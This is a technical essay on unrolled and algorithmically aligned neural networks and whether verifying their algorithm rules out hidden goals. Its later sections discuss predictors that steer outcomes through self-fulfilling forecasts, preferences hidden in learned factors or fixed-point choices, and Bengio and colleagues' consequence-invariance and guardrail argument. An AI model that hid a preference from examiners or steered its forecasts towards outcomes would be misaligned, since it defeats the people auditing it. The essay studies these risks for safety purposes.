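They tested the second version on a ten-layer LISTA trained to reproduce the results of 10,000 rounds of ISTA on small greyscale images. The constrained and ordinary networks' final estimates were equally accurate. The constrained network approached the answer gradually, while in ordinary LISTA the distance to the answer hardly changed across the intermediate layers and almost all the remaining improvement came in the last one. When the researchers left only the first layer unconstrained, that layer moved the estimate away from the answer.

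This is a realistic counterpart to the thermometer example, because ordinary LISTA kept its layout and gave accurate answers without following ISTA's gradual path. It also makes the pattern that Chen and colleagues found in LISTA's weights look less general. Training in stages doesn't seem to guarantee gradual progress either, since two staged methods behaved much like ordinary training here. But the two groups used different data and targets, and Hadou and colleagues didn't test whether the weights obeyed Chen's relation.

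The theory guarantees that each layer satisfies its constraint to within a margin ζ, with probability 1 − δ. If failures are independent, the probability that all L layers of a network do so is (1 − δ)ᴸ. With δ = 5%, that is 60% for 10 layers and 0.6% for 100.

Hadou and colleagues get around this by allowing some layers to fail. They prove that the average slope after L layers is at most

(1 − δ)ᴸ(1 − ε)ᴸ × starting slope + (1/ε)(ζ + δM/(1 − δ))

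where M is the largest slope the objective can have. The first part shrinks with depth. The second part is an error floor that no number of layers removes. Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization*, prove a similar result for a pair of networks that solve problems with side conditions. They explain that failures don't pile up because later layers shrink the errors that earlier ones introduce.

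The bound can still be too loose to be useful. Hadou and colleagues set ε to 0.05 in the LISTA experiment. With δ = 5%, the floor is then 1.05M even if ζ is zero, which guarantees nothing because the slope can never exceed M. Lowering the floor to a tenth of M would require a δ of about 0.5%, and the first part of the bound would still be 57% of the starting slope after ten layers. The trained network did much better than this, but the evidence for that comes from testing, not from the theorem.

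If the inputs come from a different distribution, the margin ζ grows in proportion to the distance between the old distribution and the new one. The constraints also concern averages, so a layer could go badly wrong on one input in 10,000 and still satisfy them if it did well enough on the others.

The theorems may also fail to hold when a computer rounds its arithmetic. Soltanalian gives the example of a network with D layers, each of which should add 1/D to a number, taking it from 0 to 1. If the computer rounds the number to the nearest multiple of Δ after every layer, and D is larger than 2/Δ, rounding removes each addition. With 1,000 layers and rounding to the nearest 0.01, the output stays at zero. Enumeration largely avoids this problem because the examiner runs each transition on the trained network itself, rounding included.

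## Whether running a known algorithm shows that a network has no goals

An examiner can prove by enumeration that a small discrete network runs breadth-first search, and few people would suspect breadth-first search of having goals. It is tempting to conclude that the network has none either, but that conclusion needs more support than it seems to. Papers on unrolled and algorithmically aligned networks generally argue for interpretability, speed or accuracy and leave agency aside. The following argument is therefore a reconstruction of what someone would have to show:

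1. The trained network runs algorithm A.
2. A does not select its outputs for their effects.
3. The parts that A leaves to training, such as factors, matrices, encoders and decoders, add no such selection.
4. The claim covers the network and not the system that people build around it.

For some networks, the evidence for premise 1 is a check of every local step, while for others it is little more than a layout that matches the algorithm's. Even if a network runs its algorithm perfectly, the other premises can still be false.

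### Prediction and choice from the same messages

Belief propagation is a natural candidate for A. Its equations multiply and sum factors, and no term in them depends on who will read the answer or what they will do with it. In the row-of-desks example, Ann's probability of having a cold comes out at 80% whether or not she will be sent home because of it.

A small calculation makes premise 2 look less secure. Suppose a clinic tosses a coin to decide which of two drugs each patient gets. Drug A cures 20% of patients and drug B cures 80%. A clerk finds the file of a cured patient with the name of the drug missing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was drug B is

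(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8

In belief propagation, the factor that links drugs to cures sends the message (0.2, 0.8), and since the coin is fair, this is also the final belief.

Now suppose a new patient arrives after the clinic has stopped assigning drugs by coin toss. A doctor enters "cured" as if it had already been observed and asks the network which drug the patient took. The network passes the same message as before and returns the same 20% and 80%. If the doctor then prescribes the drug with the higher figure, the patient's chance of a cure is 80%, compared with 50% under the coin toss. The doctor has chosen a treatment using the same calculation that the clerk used to work out which drug a patient had taken.

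The best defence of premise 2 is that the network's answer does not depend on what the doctor does next. The network would still give drug B 80% if the doctor planned to prescribe the opposite. The selection comes from a person who enters a wish as evidence and then acts on the result. This defence seems right, but it means that an examiner has to know what can enter the network as evidence and where its answers go, as well as check the message equations.

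### How close planning is to inference

Some algorithms choose actions themselves. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows how little planning differs from ordinary inference. The paper treats each kind of inference as a search for the distribution q that maximizes the sum of an energy term and an entropy term. The energy term is the same for every kind and measures how well q fits the factors. The entropy term is higher when q spreads its probability over many possibilities, and the kinds of inference differ only in how they weight its parts.

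For the clinic, with "cured" entered as evidence, the two problems are:

- Inference: maximise q(A) ln 0.2 + q(B) ln 0.8 + H(q)
- Planning: maximise q(A) ln 0.2 + q(B) ln 0.8

H(q) is the entropy of the choice between the drugs, which is largest when they are equally likely. With H(q) included, the best q is (0.2, 0.8), the Bayesian answer. Without it, the best q puts all the probability on drug B. In longer problems, planning similarly drops the entropy of each action given the current state but keeps the entropy of what happens next.

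Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues used this result to build value belief propagation, a version of belief propagation that plans. It passes messages on the same kind of graph, so an examiner who looked only at the layout could mistake it for a predictor.

In an intermediate case, H(q) has a weight of ½ instead of 1, and the odds in favour of drug B rise from 4:1 to 16:1. A learned weight of 2 on the message from the cure factor has the same effect, because it doubles the log-odds. Neural decoders for error-correcting codes learn weights of this kind, which are harmless there because none of the variables is an action. But in a graph that contains actions, such weights could move a network part of the way from prediction towards planning without changing its layout.

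A problem with two decisions can distinguish inference from planning. Suppose treatment C needs one of two follow-up therapies, one that cures 90% of patients and one that cures none. Treatment D cures 50% whatever follows. Inference treats the choice of follow-up as another coin toss, so C's chance of a cure is 45%, and the probability that a cured patient received D is 53%. A planner assumes it will choose the better follow-up, so it picks C. An examiner could give a network problems like this and see which answer it returns.

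Conditioning on success also makes planning too optimistic. A traveller who assumes they will arrive on time should infer that traffic will be light, which is a poor basis for deciding when to leave. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) calls this optimistic inference, and combines the planning correction with further entropy terms that favour gathering information. In three small grid worlds, the full combination did better than versions that lacked the planning correction or the information terms. Faithful inference is therefore a rather weak planner, which is mildly reassuring, but there are known ways to convert it into a better one.

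### A legible planner

Some reference algorithms are planners from the start. Value iteration works out how good each state is for an agent that acts well from then on:

new V(s) = the largest, over actions a, of R(s, a) + γ × (average V of the states that a leads to)

R is the immediate reward, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. On the four-town map, let the destination be C, the reward for each road be minus its length, and γ be 1. The values settle at 0 for C, −1 for B, −4 for A and −6 for S, and the best first move from S is the road to A. This calculation uses the same arithmetic as Bellman–Ford to choose a route.

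Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, built an agent around this algorithm, which they call XLVIN. It has four parts:

- The encoder turns the current state, such as a game screen, into a vector.
- The transition model predicts how each action would change that vector.
- The executor, a graph neural network, combines the predicted vectors as a step of value iteration would.
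- The actor turns the result into a probability for each action.

The researchers trained the executor to imitate value iteration on random artificial problems, then froze it because further training could have made it stop following the algorithm. They trained the rest of the agent by reinforcement learning. After only ten practice runs at balancing a pole on a cart, XLVIN scored 199 out of 200, while an otherwise similar agent without the planning parts scored 105.

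XLVIN fails premise 2 by design, because value iteration picks actions for the rewards they lead to. The agent is also fairly legible. Deac and colleagues tested it on mazes, where they could calculate the true value of every square, and used linear regression to predict those values from the network's vectors. After the executor ran, the fit was almost perfect (an R² of about 1). A network can therefore follow a known algorithm closely and still be an agent. Legibility helps an examiner find out which algorithm the network runs, and in this case that discovery should count against the claim that the network has no goals.

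The maze tests also show that XLVIN's goal is in its encoder. The encoder's vectors already predicted the true values with an R² of about 0.85 before the executor ran. Before reinforcement learning, the encoder arranged a maze's squares roughly as they were laid out in the maze, but after nine levels of training, it arranged them by their distance from the exit. The executor has no target of its own. Deac and colleagues used the same one for several different games, and an examiner could verify every step it takes without learning any agent's goal. The actor also receives the encoder's vector directly, so information can reach the output without passing through the algorithm.

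### Where the learned parts could hold a preference

XLVIN is openly an agent, but premise 3 has to hold for networks that designers intend as predictors. A preference could most simply enter such a network through a learned factor. Nuijten and colleagues encode a reward R(x) as an ordinary factor proportional to exp(R(x)). Ann's cough contributed a factor of 4 if she has a cold and 1 if she doesn't. A reward of ln 4, or about 1.4, for Ann having a cold would contribute the same numbers and make every later message identical, so belief propagation cannot distinguish evidence from desire.

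Suppose training had left the clinic's network with a factor that equals 4 for a cure and 1 for a failure. With no evidence entered, the score for drug A would be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, and the score for drug B would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. The network would predict that the next patient has a 68% chance of getting drug B, although the clinic still decides by coin toss. If the clinic ordered its stock from these forecasts, it might run short of drug A and make the forecast come true.

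An examiner can easily catch this fault by entering no evidence and comparing the network's predictions with the known 50%, because genuine evidence contributes a factor only when somebody has observed it. A preference spread across many factors is harder to catch. Ten factors that each favour an outcome by only 15% together favour it by a factor of about 4, so an audit needs tight tolerances and has to test combinations of factors as well as single ones.

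A goal could also affect which fixed point BPNN-D reaches, because its learned operator helps determine this. The design's guarantees would still hold if the operator regularly settled on the fixed point most favourable to some outcome. An examiner could look for this by running ordinary belief propagation from many starting points, listing the fixed points it finds, and checking whether the ones BPNN-D reaches tend to favour a particular outcome.

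As in XLVIN, a powerful encoder can do much of the computation before the algorithm starts. Designers can limit this by keeping the encoders linear, as Ibarz and colleagues do, because a linear map can rescale and mix numbers but cannot compare two of them and act on the result. The problem then moves to the shared processor, whose message function is a three-layer network. If each layer is 128 numbers wide, that network has about 131,000 weights, and the same weights are used for all 30 algorithms.

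An examiner may also mistake a network's representation of someone else's preference for a preference of its own. To predict the moves of a strong chess player, a network needs a part that gives high scores to winning moves. An examiner who found that part might think the network wanted to win, when it only represents a player who does. Changing the evidence about the player can help distinguish the two. If the input shows that the player is trying to lose to a child, the network's predictions should switch to bad moves. A preference of the network's own would persist and would affect answers unrelated to that player.

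Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about their ideal predictor, which may contain models of malicious agents without being one. They add that modelling such an agent honestly makes the system more cautious, because it raises the estimated risk of harm and so makes the system more likely to withhold its answer. A harder problem is that predicting a good planner may require planning. A network that can work out a chess player's best move has the machinery to work out its own best move. It remains a predictor because this machinery feeds only into claims about the player, so an examiner would have to check those connections as well as the machinery.

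### Whether a double weight is a goal

LawZero's definition of goal-directedness would make premise 3 much harder to satisfy, because Fornasiere and colleagues count even a double-weighted classifier as having a preference.

In the screening example from the background section, 9 of the 98 patients who test positive are ill, so the correct probability is about 9%. If the loss counts every ill patient twice, the probability that minimizes it becomes 18 / (18 + 89), or about 17%. The classifier then overstates the risk, and more patients will probably come back for further tests.

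But this overstatement does not depend on whether patients come back. Suppose two patients have the same medical evidence, but one will return whatever the report says and the other will return only if it says at least 50%. The double-weighted classifier reports 17% to both. A classifier that chose its reports to bring patients back would report 50% or more to the second patient and would have no reason to change the first patient's figure. We can therefore tell the two classifiers apart by holding the medical evidence fixed and varying how patients respond to the report.

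On the definition used here, the double-weighted classifier has a bias, not a goal. Any goal belongs to the designers, who may have chosen the weight because missed cancers are worse than false alarms. LawZero's wider definition is still useful in practice because it lets a reviewer object to a slanted loss function before training, without having to predict what the finished network will do. It may also catch biases that matter in combination. One fixed weight cannot steer much, but thousands of biases that happened to favour the same outcome could have much the same effect as a goal.

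### When the learned parts are small enough to audit

The strongest reply to the objections to premise 3 is that a legible structure limits where a preference could be. In an ordinary network, it could be anywhere in the weights. If an examiner verifies every step of belief propagation, it can only be in the factors, in the choice between fixed points, or in whatever prepares the evidence and reads out the answer.

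How much this helps depends on the size of those parts:

| Learned part | Size | What an examiner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Settings of a 16-layer analytic LISTA | 32 numbers | Read all of them |
| State changes in the discrete breadth-first search network | 4 cases for nodes, at most 18 for edges | Run every case |
| Factor linking 3 yes-or-no variables | 8 entries | Compare each entry with data |
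| Factor linking 20 yes-or-no variables | About a million entries | Check a sample |
| Message function in Ibarz and colleagues' processor | About 131,000 weights | Test behaviour, interpret parts |
| Denoiser in the unfolded telescope sampler | 88 million weights | Test behaviour, interpret parts |

A part of any size is much easier to audit if the examiner knows from another source what it should contain. A telescope's response can be checked against a formula, and a clinic's cure rates against its records, but there is no outside standard for CRATE's dictionaries, so even a small one would need some interpretation.

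The information that reaches the part also matters. A factor that receives only three bits of a noisy codeword cannot favour answers that will please a particular reader, because it receives no information about the reader. Free text may contain clues about who is asking and why. A part is therefore roughly "small enough" if the examiner can list or closely sample everything it might do, has something independent to compare it with, and can rule out inputs that reveal how people will use the answer. The factors of a modest diagnostic model could pass this test, but a large denoiser or language encoder would not, so verifying the algorithm around it gives little evidence about whether the network has goals.

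### The system around the network

Premise 4 limits the conclusion, and critics can reasonably ask whether the limited conclusion is still useful. A network that grades chess moves becomes a chess player when someone connects it to a program that plays the top-graded move. Bengio and colleagues accept that their own design has this limit. The code around their predictor, which they call a scaffold, may also invoke an untrusted agent, and the whole system can then be an agent even if the predictor isn't.

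They reply that the scaffold's goals are explicit. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of a specified harm too far, and that choice is plainly based on consequences. The scaffold may also have to choose between several self-fulfilling forecasts, and it could pick the one with the lowest predicted harm. The system may still do harm, but in both cases a person can read the rule and object to it, which nobody can do with a preference hidden in a network's weights. Premise 4 is therefore a smaller concession than it seems.

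However, a system's goals can still shape the network inside it. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a predictor, deploys them all, and keeps the one whose users renew most often. Even if each version was trained honestly on fixed data and the scaffold is fully public, the network the company keeps has its particular errors partly because of their effect on renewals. Premise 4 can exclude the company's goals from the claim, but it can't exclude their effect on which weights the company keeps, so the problem returns under premise 3.

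### Arguing from training instead of inspection

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on rules for training. They do not assume that anyone can identify the algorithm in the finished network.

The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset. Most text enters this dataset as a record that somebody said something at a certain time. Whether the claim was true is a separate, unobserved fact that the predictor has to estimate. A sentence like "I must not be switched off" is therefore evidence about its author, and adopting it would not improve the predictor's estimates.

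The main rule for training is consequence invariance. Informally, developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers bring about, whether they observe those consequences, predict them or merely want them. The rule covers the loss, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep, so it would forbid the company's selection by renewals. It would also rule out XLVIN without inspecting the network, because XLVIN's training signal is the reward its actions earn. LISTA satisfies the rule because its loss compares outputs with a fixed set of signals. A predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If developers later observe what its answers led to, they may add those observations to the dataset for a future training run.

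The formal version uses symmetry. Let σ be a rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past alone and does not change any event's prior probability. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every question,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The true posterior has this property. The dataset lies in the past, so σ does not affect it, and the posterior is a ratio of prior probabilities, which σ preserves.

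Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that starts at zero and moves one step left or right along a line. If the published forecast gives "right" a probability between 25% and 75%, the marker moves right with that probability, so any forecast in that range would be accurate. A predictor with a goal could choose among these forecasts to bring the marker to +5, by forecasting that "right" is more likely whenever the marker is below 5 and that "left" is more likely whenever it is above.

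Swapping left and right is one of the permitted rearrangements, so an invariant predictor must give "right" at any position the same probability it gives "left" at the mirror-image position. If it gives "right" 70% at +3, it must give "left" 70% at −3, which leaves 30% for "right". The predictor that steers towards +5 would need to favour "right" at both positions, so it is not invariant.

The same example shows the limits of this protection. A predictor that always pushes the marker back towards zero treats the two sides alike, so it passes the test. In the paper's variant, the marker moves around a ring from a random starting point, and no target is possible because all positions are equivalent. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the situation has, which the paper does not analyse. The outcomes people worry about most seem to have few. For example, a world where humans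 can switch an AI off is not the mirror image of one where they can't, and the two are unlikely to have equal prior probability in any useful sense. In such cases, any assurance comes mostly from the informal rule and the argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

### The rarity of dangerous predictors

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, uses Go to explain rarity. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn and a game takes about 100 such moves, a player who moves at random has about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of winning. Reliable success at a difficult task requires many coordinated choices, which hardly any random policies make.

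The 2026 paper applies this to predictors behind a guardrail. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it with the guardrail raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set threshold, compared with a system that never answers. Because the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, a dangerous predictor has to underestimate the risk repeatedly and in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

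Their main theorem, number 5.26, does not assume independence. It sorts predictors into narrow bands by training loss and uses two quantities:

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks.
- C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R, because the dangerous share within each band is at most C × R and an average over the bands cannot exceed that. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of one billion, the theorem would guarantee nothing, because the bound would be 1.

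The theorem assumes that a finite C exists but does not show that R or C is small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly. They argue informally that R should be small because few errors fit together into a harmful plan. They also argue that C should be small because nothing in the training signal points towards dangerous predictors, so any enrichment would have to come from accidental correlations. They suggest looking for such correlations among predictors with similar losses, by testing whether the gradients or curvature of the loss predict some stand-in for danger.

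The weak point is that a network's errors come from the same weights, so one fault can cause thousands of errors that fit together. For example, six of the 23 networks flooded prematurely in breadth-first search. If such a flood were the harm, C × R for that set-up would have to be about a quarter or more, even though a flood can involve about a thousand simultaneous errors.

In defence of the argument, the floods were not directed at any goal, and the training set contained almost no graphs of the kind that triggered them. Bengio and colleagues require training to give substantial weight to questions about the relevant harm. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training set removed the floods, which supports that requirement but also suggests that how rare a disaster is depends more on what training covers than on how many separate errors the disaster would take.

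The paper lists other limits. The guarantee does not cover misuse, adversarial questions, interactions between several predictors, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It relies on the posterior's own estimates of danger, so it offers no protection against a hazard that the data do not reveal. It also needs a separate check that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk. The process for turning raw text into attributed statements is still a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm.

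### What inspection could add

Bengio and colleagues note that a search for dangerous predictors can refute the claim that they are rare but cannot establish it. Showing that they are rare, they say, requires structural arguments or carefully calibrated sampling. A known algorithm could support a structural argument, because it restricts what a predictor can compute. If a network's design guarantees that its fixed points are those of belief propagation for all weights, and the network runs until it settles, its errors can come only from the factors, the choice of fixed point, and the parts that handle inputs and outputs.

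That restriction does not necessarily make dangerous predictors rarer. A factor graph might use one factor in every question about a certain harm, and a single wrong entry in that factor would lower all the risk estimates. Coordinated errors would then be easier to produce than in a network with no such shared part, but also much easier to find, because the examiner could check that entry directly. This may be a good tradeoff for safety, provided that somebody does the check.

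Inspection can also help the people who deploy a predictor determine whether their particular network is among the bad ones, whereas the theorem gives a probability over many possible training runs. The paper's remaining concern about a hidden optimiser also applies to a particular network. If an examiner has verified the algorithm's steps, such an optimiser has to fit inside the remaining learned parts, and it has less room if those parts are small.

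The training argument is most useful for components that are too large to inspect. Nobody can read 88 million weights, but developers can document that they trained a denoiser on a fixed set of images and never selected it for the effects of its outputs. They could therefore verify the steps of the algorithm, audit the small factors, and rely on the training record for the large components. Both methods can miss at least one problem, a doctored dataset. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has engineered the dataset to steer the posterior. If someone has, a factor can still match the frequencies in the dataset, so comparing the two won't reveal the tampering.

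## What capability is given up

Verifying a network's algorithm and auditing its small parts is worthwhile only if the network is good enough to use. Building around a known algorithm limits what a network can compute, and it often requires the designer to supply a correct model of the problem or a record of the intermediate steps. In return, the designer usually gets a small, fast network that needs little training data, and on some tasks there is no loss of accuracy.

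### Four versions of one solver

Shlezinger and colleagues compared their four families of unrolled network on a single task, robust principal component analysis. The aim is to split a table of numbers into a simple background and some scattered exceptions. If each column were a frame of security footage, the background would be the empty car park and the exceptions would be people walking through it. In symbols,

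X = LRᵀ + ΨY

where LRᵀ is the background, Y is a table that is mostly zeros, and Ψ is a known transform that turns Y into the exceptions as they appear in X.

In the test, X was a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. The background had rank 5, so about 10,000 numbers were enough to describe its million entries, and 10% of Y's entries were nonzero. In each round, the classical solver subtracts its current estimate of the background from X, soft-thresholds the remainder to get Y, and then adjusts L and R by gradient steps. With hand-tuned settings it took more than 100,000 rounds to converge, while the unrolled versions had ten rounds each.

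The most conservative version learns two step sizes and a threshold per round, or 30 numbers in all. The version with learned corrections has about 3 million parameters, and the one with a neural network inside each round has about 10 million. Shlezinger and colleagues rate the families as follows:

| What the network learns | Interpretability | Freedom to depart from the assumed objective |
|---|---|---|
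| Solver settings | Full | Little |
| Parameters of the objective | Some, since learned values can be linked to each round's objective | Considerable |
| Corrections to the solver's steps | Largely preserved | Little, apart from the corrections |
| A neural network in each round | Partial, since only the values passed between rounds keep their meaning | The most of the four |
| Everything (an ordinary network) | None | Complete |

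When the networks had the correct description of the problem, all four reached about the same accuracy, so a network with ten million parameters did no better than one with 30. This is not very surprising, because the data came from the same equation that the solver assumes, so the larger networks had nothing extra to learn.

The versions differed when the researchers supplied a noisy description instead. The network that learns the objective's parameters performed clearly best, probably because it can relearn Ψ. The version with a neural network in each round has more freedom in principle, but it starts from the faulty description, and training had difficulty moving it far enough away. All four still beat the classical solver. More learned freedom therefore improved accuracy when the assumed model was wrong, but it helped most when the network could change the part that was wrong. The disadvantage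 of structure is easier to see on photographs, where nobody has a correct equation to start from and CRATE performs worse than ordinary vision transformers.

Even the 30-number version did poorly when it was trained with a loss that covered only the final output. Training one round at a time worked better, and training that way first and then adjusting all the rounds together worked best. At least here, a training method that keeps the intermediate estimates meaningful also improved accuracy.

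### Savings in data, and larger inputs

Small networks should also need fewer examples. For unrolled sparse-recovery networks, Shlezinger and colleagues report a bound on the gap between the error on training data and the error on new data. It grows in proportion to

√(P log K / n)

where P is the number of learned parameters, K the number of rounds and n the number of examples. Going from 30 parameters to 10 million without loosening this bound would take over 300,000 times as many examples. Trained networks often do much better than such bounds, so the real saving is probably far smaller.

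Restrictions can also help a network handle larger inputs. Mohsenvand tested his cold attention design, which carries only comparison results from round to round, on a map of 250 towns. The farthest town was 63 roads from the start, while routes in training had at most 15. Cold attention found the right predecessor for every town. Three copies of a freer version, which carries real numbers between rounds, got 58, 27 and 137 towns right after the same number of rounds. The comparison slightly favored cold attention, because a fixed rule added up the road lengths for it.

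But the restricted version suits fewer problems. Mohsenvand used it for 12 of the 30 CLRS tasks, those whose answers depend on the input numbers only through comparisons. The other 18 needed the freer version. On nine of the 12, the restricted version got every test input right.

### What a restricted network cannot compute

Aligned networks have no special ability to represent algorithms. In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) prove that ordinary feedforward networks can imitate many classical algorithms with roughly as much computation as the algorithms themselves need. For example, Floyd–Warshall takes about k³ operations to find the shortest routes between all pairs of k towns, and a network can copy it operation by operation. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that most architectures share the power to approximate functions, so designers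 should compare them on other grounds, such as how well they train.

A large enough ordinary network can implement the reference algorithm and many other computations. Algorithmic alignment makes training more likely to find the algorithm, and strict forms of alignment rule out many of the other computations, including some useful ones.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, at Yandex Research, point out that their discrete reasoner cannot average a node's neighbours in one step, because hard attention lets through only the message with the highest score. If three neighbours hold the values 3, 5 and 10, ordinary attention with equal weights returns 6, while hard attention has to return one of the three values. The network could compute the average over several steps, for instance by collecting one value at a time, but a node with 1,000 neighbours might then need 1,000 steps.

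This limitation is a problem for an inference network because belief propagation has to combine messages from all of a variable's neighbours. The discrete design could do some of this in its external number module, which can add log-odds. But computing a factor's message also involves multiplying probabilities and summing over combinations of values, and the published module can only increment, move and add numbers. Someone would have to extend the module before the design could run belief propagation and keep its guarantees.

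For some problems, extra rounds do not help. Mohsenvand's layer checks pairs of variables through a third. This is enough for two-colouring a graph, and after training on at most 32 variables, the layer was right on every test problem with 500. But it fails on parity equations such as "x + y + z is odd", because a set of them can look consistent in every small group of variables and still be contradictory as a whole. Mohsenvand proves that no network limited to this kind of checking can decide whether such equations have a solution, whatever its weights and however long it runs. In the experiment, as predicted, the layer's answer did not depend on whether a solution existed. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can decide this quickly.

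### Training without the intermediate states

Discrete reasoners depend on hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried to train them without hints and failed even on breadth-first search, which should be easy because its runs are short and two states per node are enough. They varied the size of the training graphs, the number of states, the length of training and the schedule for hardening the network's choices, but the best networks still tended to use their states to count links from the start node.

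Adding states could produce a perfect validation score, but the network would still fail on any graph deeper than those it had seen. A network with only two states has too few to count. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that, for such a network, a perfect score on varied enough graphs would imply a correct method for every size, but they never found one in training. Mohsenvand puts the hint-free version's accuracy at 79% of nodes on 64-node graphs.

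The network in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* needed a separate target for the end of each insertion in addition to hints. During training it received the correct state before every step, which requires a complete record of each run. The design is specific to insertion sort, so another algorithm would need its own labels and perhaps its own extra targets.

Cold attention reduces this burden because it trains on answers alone, but the designer must still choose training examples that cover the right cases. One CLRS task is to find groups of nodes that can all reach one another, and small random graphs rarely contain the difficult cases. When Mohsenvand added small graphs on which several saved networks disagreed, the score rose from 90.0% to 97.1%. On another task, building an optimal search tree, training does not find the necessary recurrence.

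### Joining a graph reasoner to a language model

Aligned networks need their input in a fixed format, and most problems arrive as text. One solution is to let a language model handle the text and an aligned network handle the algorithm. In *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues (2024) built a hybrid called TransNAR, which combines a small transformer of 70 million parameters with a graph reasoner like that of Ibarz and colleagues, already trained on the CLRS algorithms. The reasoner's weights stay frozen because further training would destroy its robustness. Extra attention layers let each word token draw on the reasoner's vectors for nodes and edges.

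TransNAR was trained on text versions of the CLRS problems with 4 to 8 items and with 12 items, then tested on problems with 10, 12 and 14. It beat the transformer alone on most algorithms. On sizes not used in training, it led by more than 20 percentage points in several of the eight groups of algorithms. Part of the gain came from giving answers of the right length, which the transformer alone often failed to do. TransNAR did no better on four tasks that involve searching for a position in a list, such as binary search.

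Fourteen items is only slightly more than 12, and TransNAR received each problem as a ready-made graph as well as in words, an advantage it wouldn't have with ordinary text. Most of the system also remains uninspected. The transformer writes the answer and can ignore the reasoner's vectors, so even a proof about the reasoner would not cover the output, and the reasoner came with no such proof. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners informed Large Language Model for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) later applied a similar combination to planning routes for several agents.

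*UltRAG* (Georgiev, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) connects a language model and a graph network in a form that a person can read. The system answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "Ann works at Oxford". GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, turns each question into a formal query. The graph network then executes the query step by step and gives every entity a probability of being an answer. GPT-5 makes the final choice from the 50 most probable entities.

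The researchers tested this on questions that often require several steps through Wikidata, a public database with 116 million entities and 1.6 billion relations. Scores combine how many right answers a system finds with how many of its answers are right:

| System | Relevant part of the graph supplied | Question only, starting from all of Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.2 | – |
| Best competing system | 81.6 | 56.9 |
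| UltRAG | 89.3 | 66.6 |

Georgiev and colleagues also ran the same queries through an exact program. The graph network achieved an average improvement of 24% over it in how often a right answer reached the top ten. An exact program follows only the links that are in the database, so one missing fact or slightly wrong relation can leave it without an answer. The graph network estimates which links are probably missing. Its advantage therefore comes from a part of its computation that has no counterpart in the exact algorithm, so an examiner can't check that part against the algorithm.

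A user can still read the query and check whether it matches the question, but the link estimates and GPT-5's two contributions remain opaque. GPT-5 can also use its own knowledge to override the graph network, although it chose one of the 50 candidates in at least 94% of its responses.

UltRAG costs less than two cents per question. Executing the query takes about 0.15 seconds or less on average, not counting the calls to GPT-5 or the time spent finding the relevant part of the database. It is fast partly because it first cuts Wikidata down to at most 30,000 entities near those in the question. For now, the designs with the strongest proofs are also among the hardest to scale. Cold attention would struggle even with 30,000 entities, because it would have to process 900 million pairs and 27 trillion triples in every round.

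### Compared with general models in late 2026

Mohsenvand compares cold attention with frontier models on CLUTRR, a benchmark of short family stories in which each question asks how two people are related. When cold attention received the correct family graph, it was right on every story with five to ten relations. When a frozen language model of 7 billion parameters had to read the relations from the text, the combined system got 64.6% right, compared with 33.3% for the language model alone and 73.2% for the best frontier reasoning model.

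The aligned layer nearly doubled the small model's score. Most of the remaining errors presumably come from reading the stories, since the layer makes almost none when it is given the graph. The frontier model, which has no verified part, did better than the hybrid. The comparison does not show how much the layer would add to a frontier model, because Mohsenvand's reader was much smaller.

General models can also use exact algorithms by calling external tools. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) observe in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that current frontier models already use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers, both in training and when answering questions. A model that calls a sorting program doesn't need to sort in its own weights. Bounsi and colleagues ruled out such tools in their tests, so their results do not show that TransNAR would beat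 a language model that can run code.

Aligned networks therefore have fewer advantages than the benchmarks suggest. They are useful where an answer has to come quickly, as in a radio receiver, or where the data are too incomplete for an exact program, as in Wikidata. General models accept a problem as a person states it, and can switch from writing code to proving a theorem without a new architecture. Where a proof checker is available, people can also verify a general model's output without knowing how the model produced it, but few questions about the future or about people can be checked this way.

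### A predictor over ordinary sentences

The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose has to answer such questions. It can give a probability directly, in one pass through a neural network, or reason through explanations. In the second mode, a learned component called the Explainer proposes statements relevant to the question. The predictor estimates how likely these are to be true and averages its answer over them.

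Some of these parts have a reference algorithm and others don't:

| Part of the predictor | Reference algorithm |
|---|---|
| Turning raw text into records of who said what | None so far, only a list of requirements |
| Proposing explanations | None |
| Judging how likely a statement is to be true | None |
| Averaging over sampled explanations | Monte Carlo averaging |
| Combining evidence once the probabilities are given | Bayes' rule, belief propagation |

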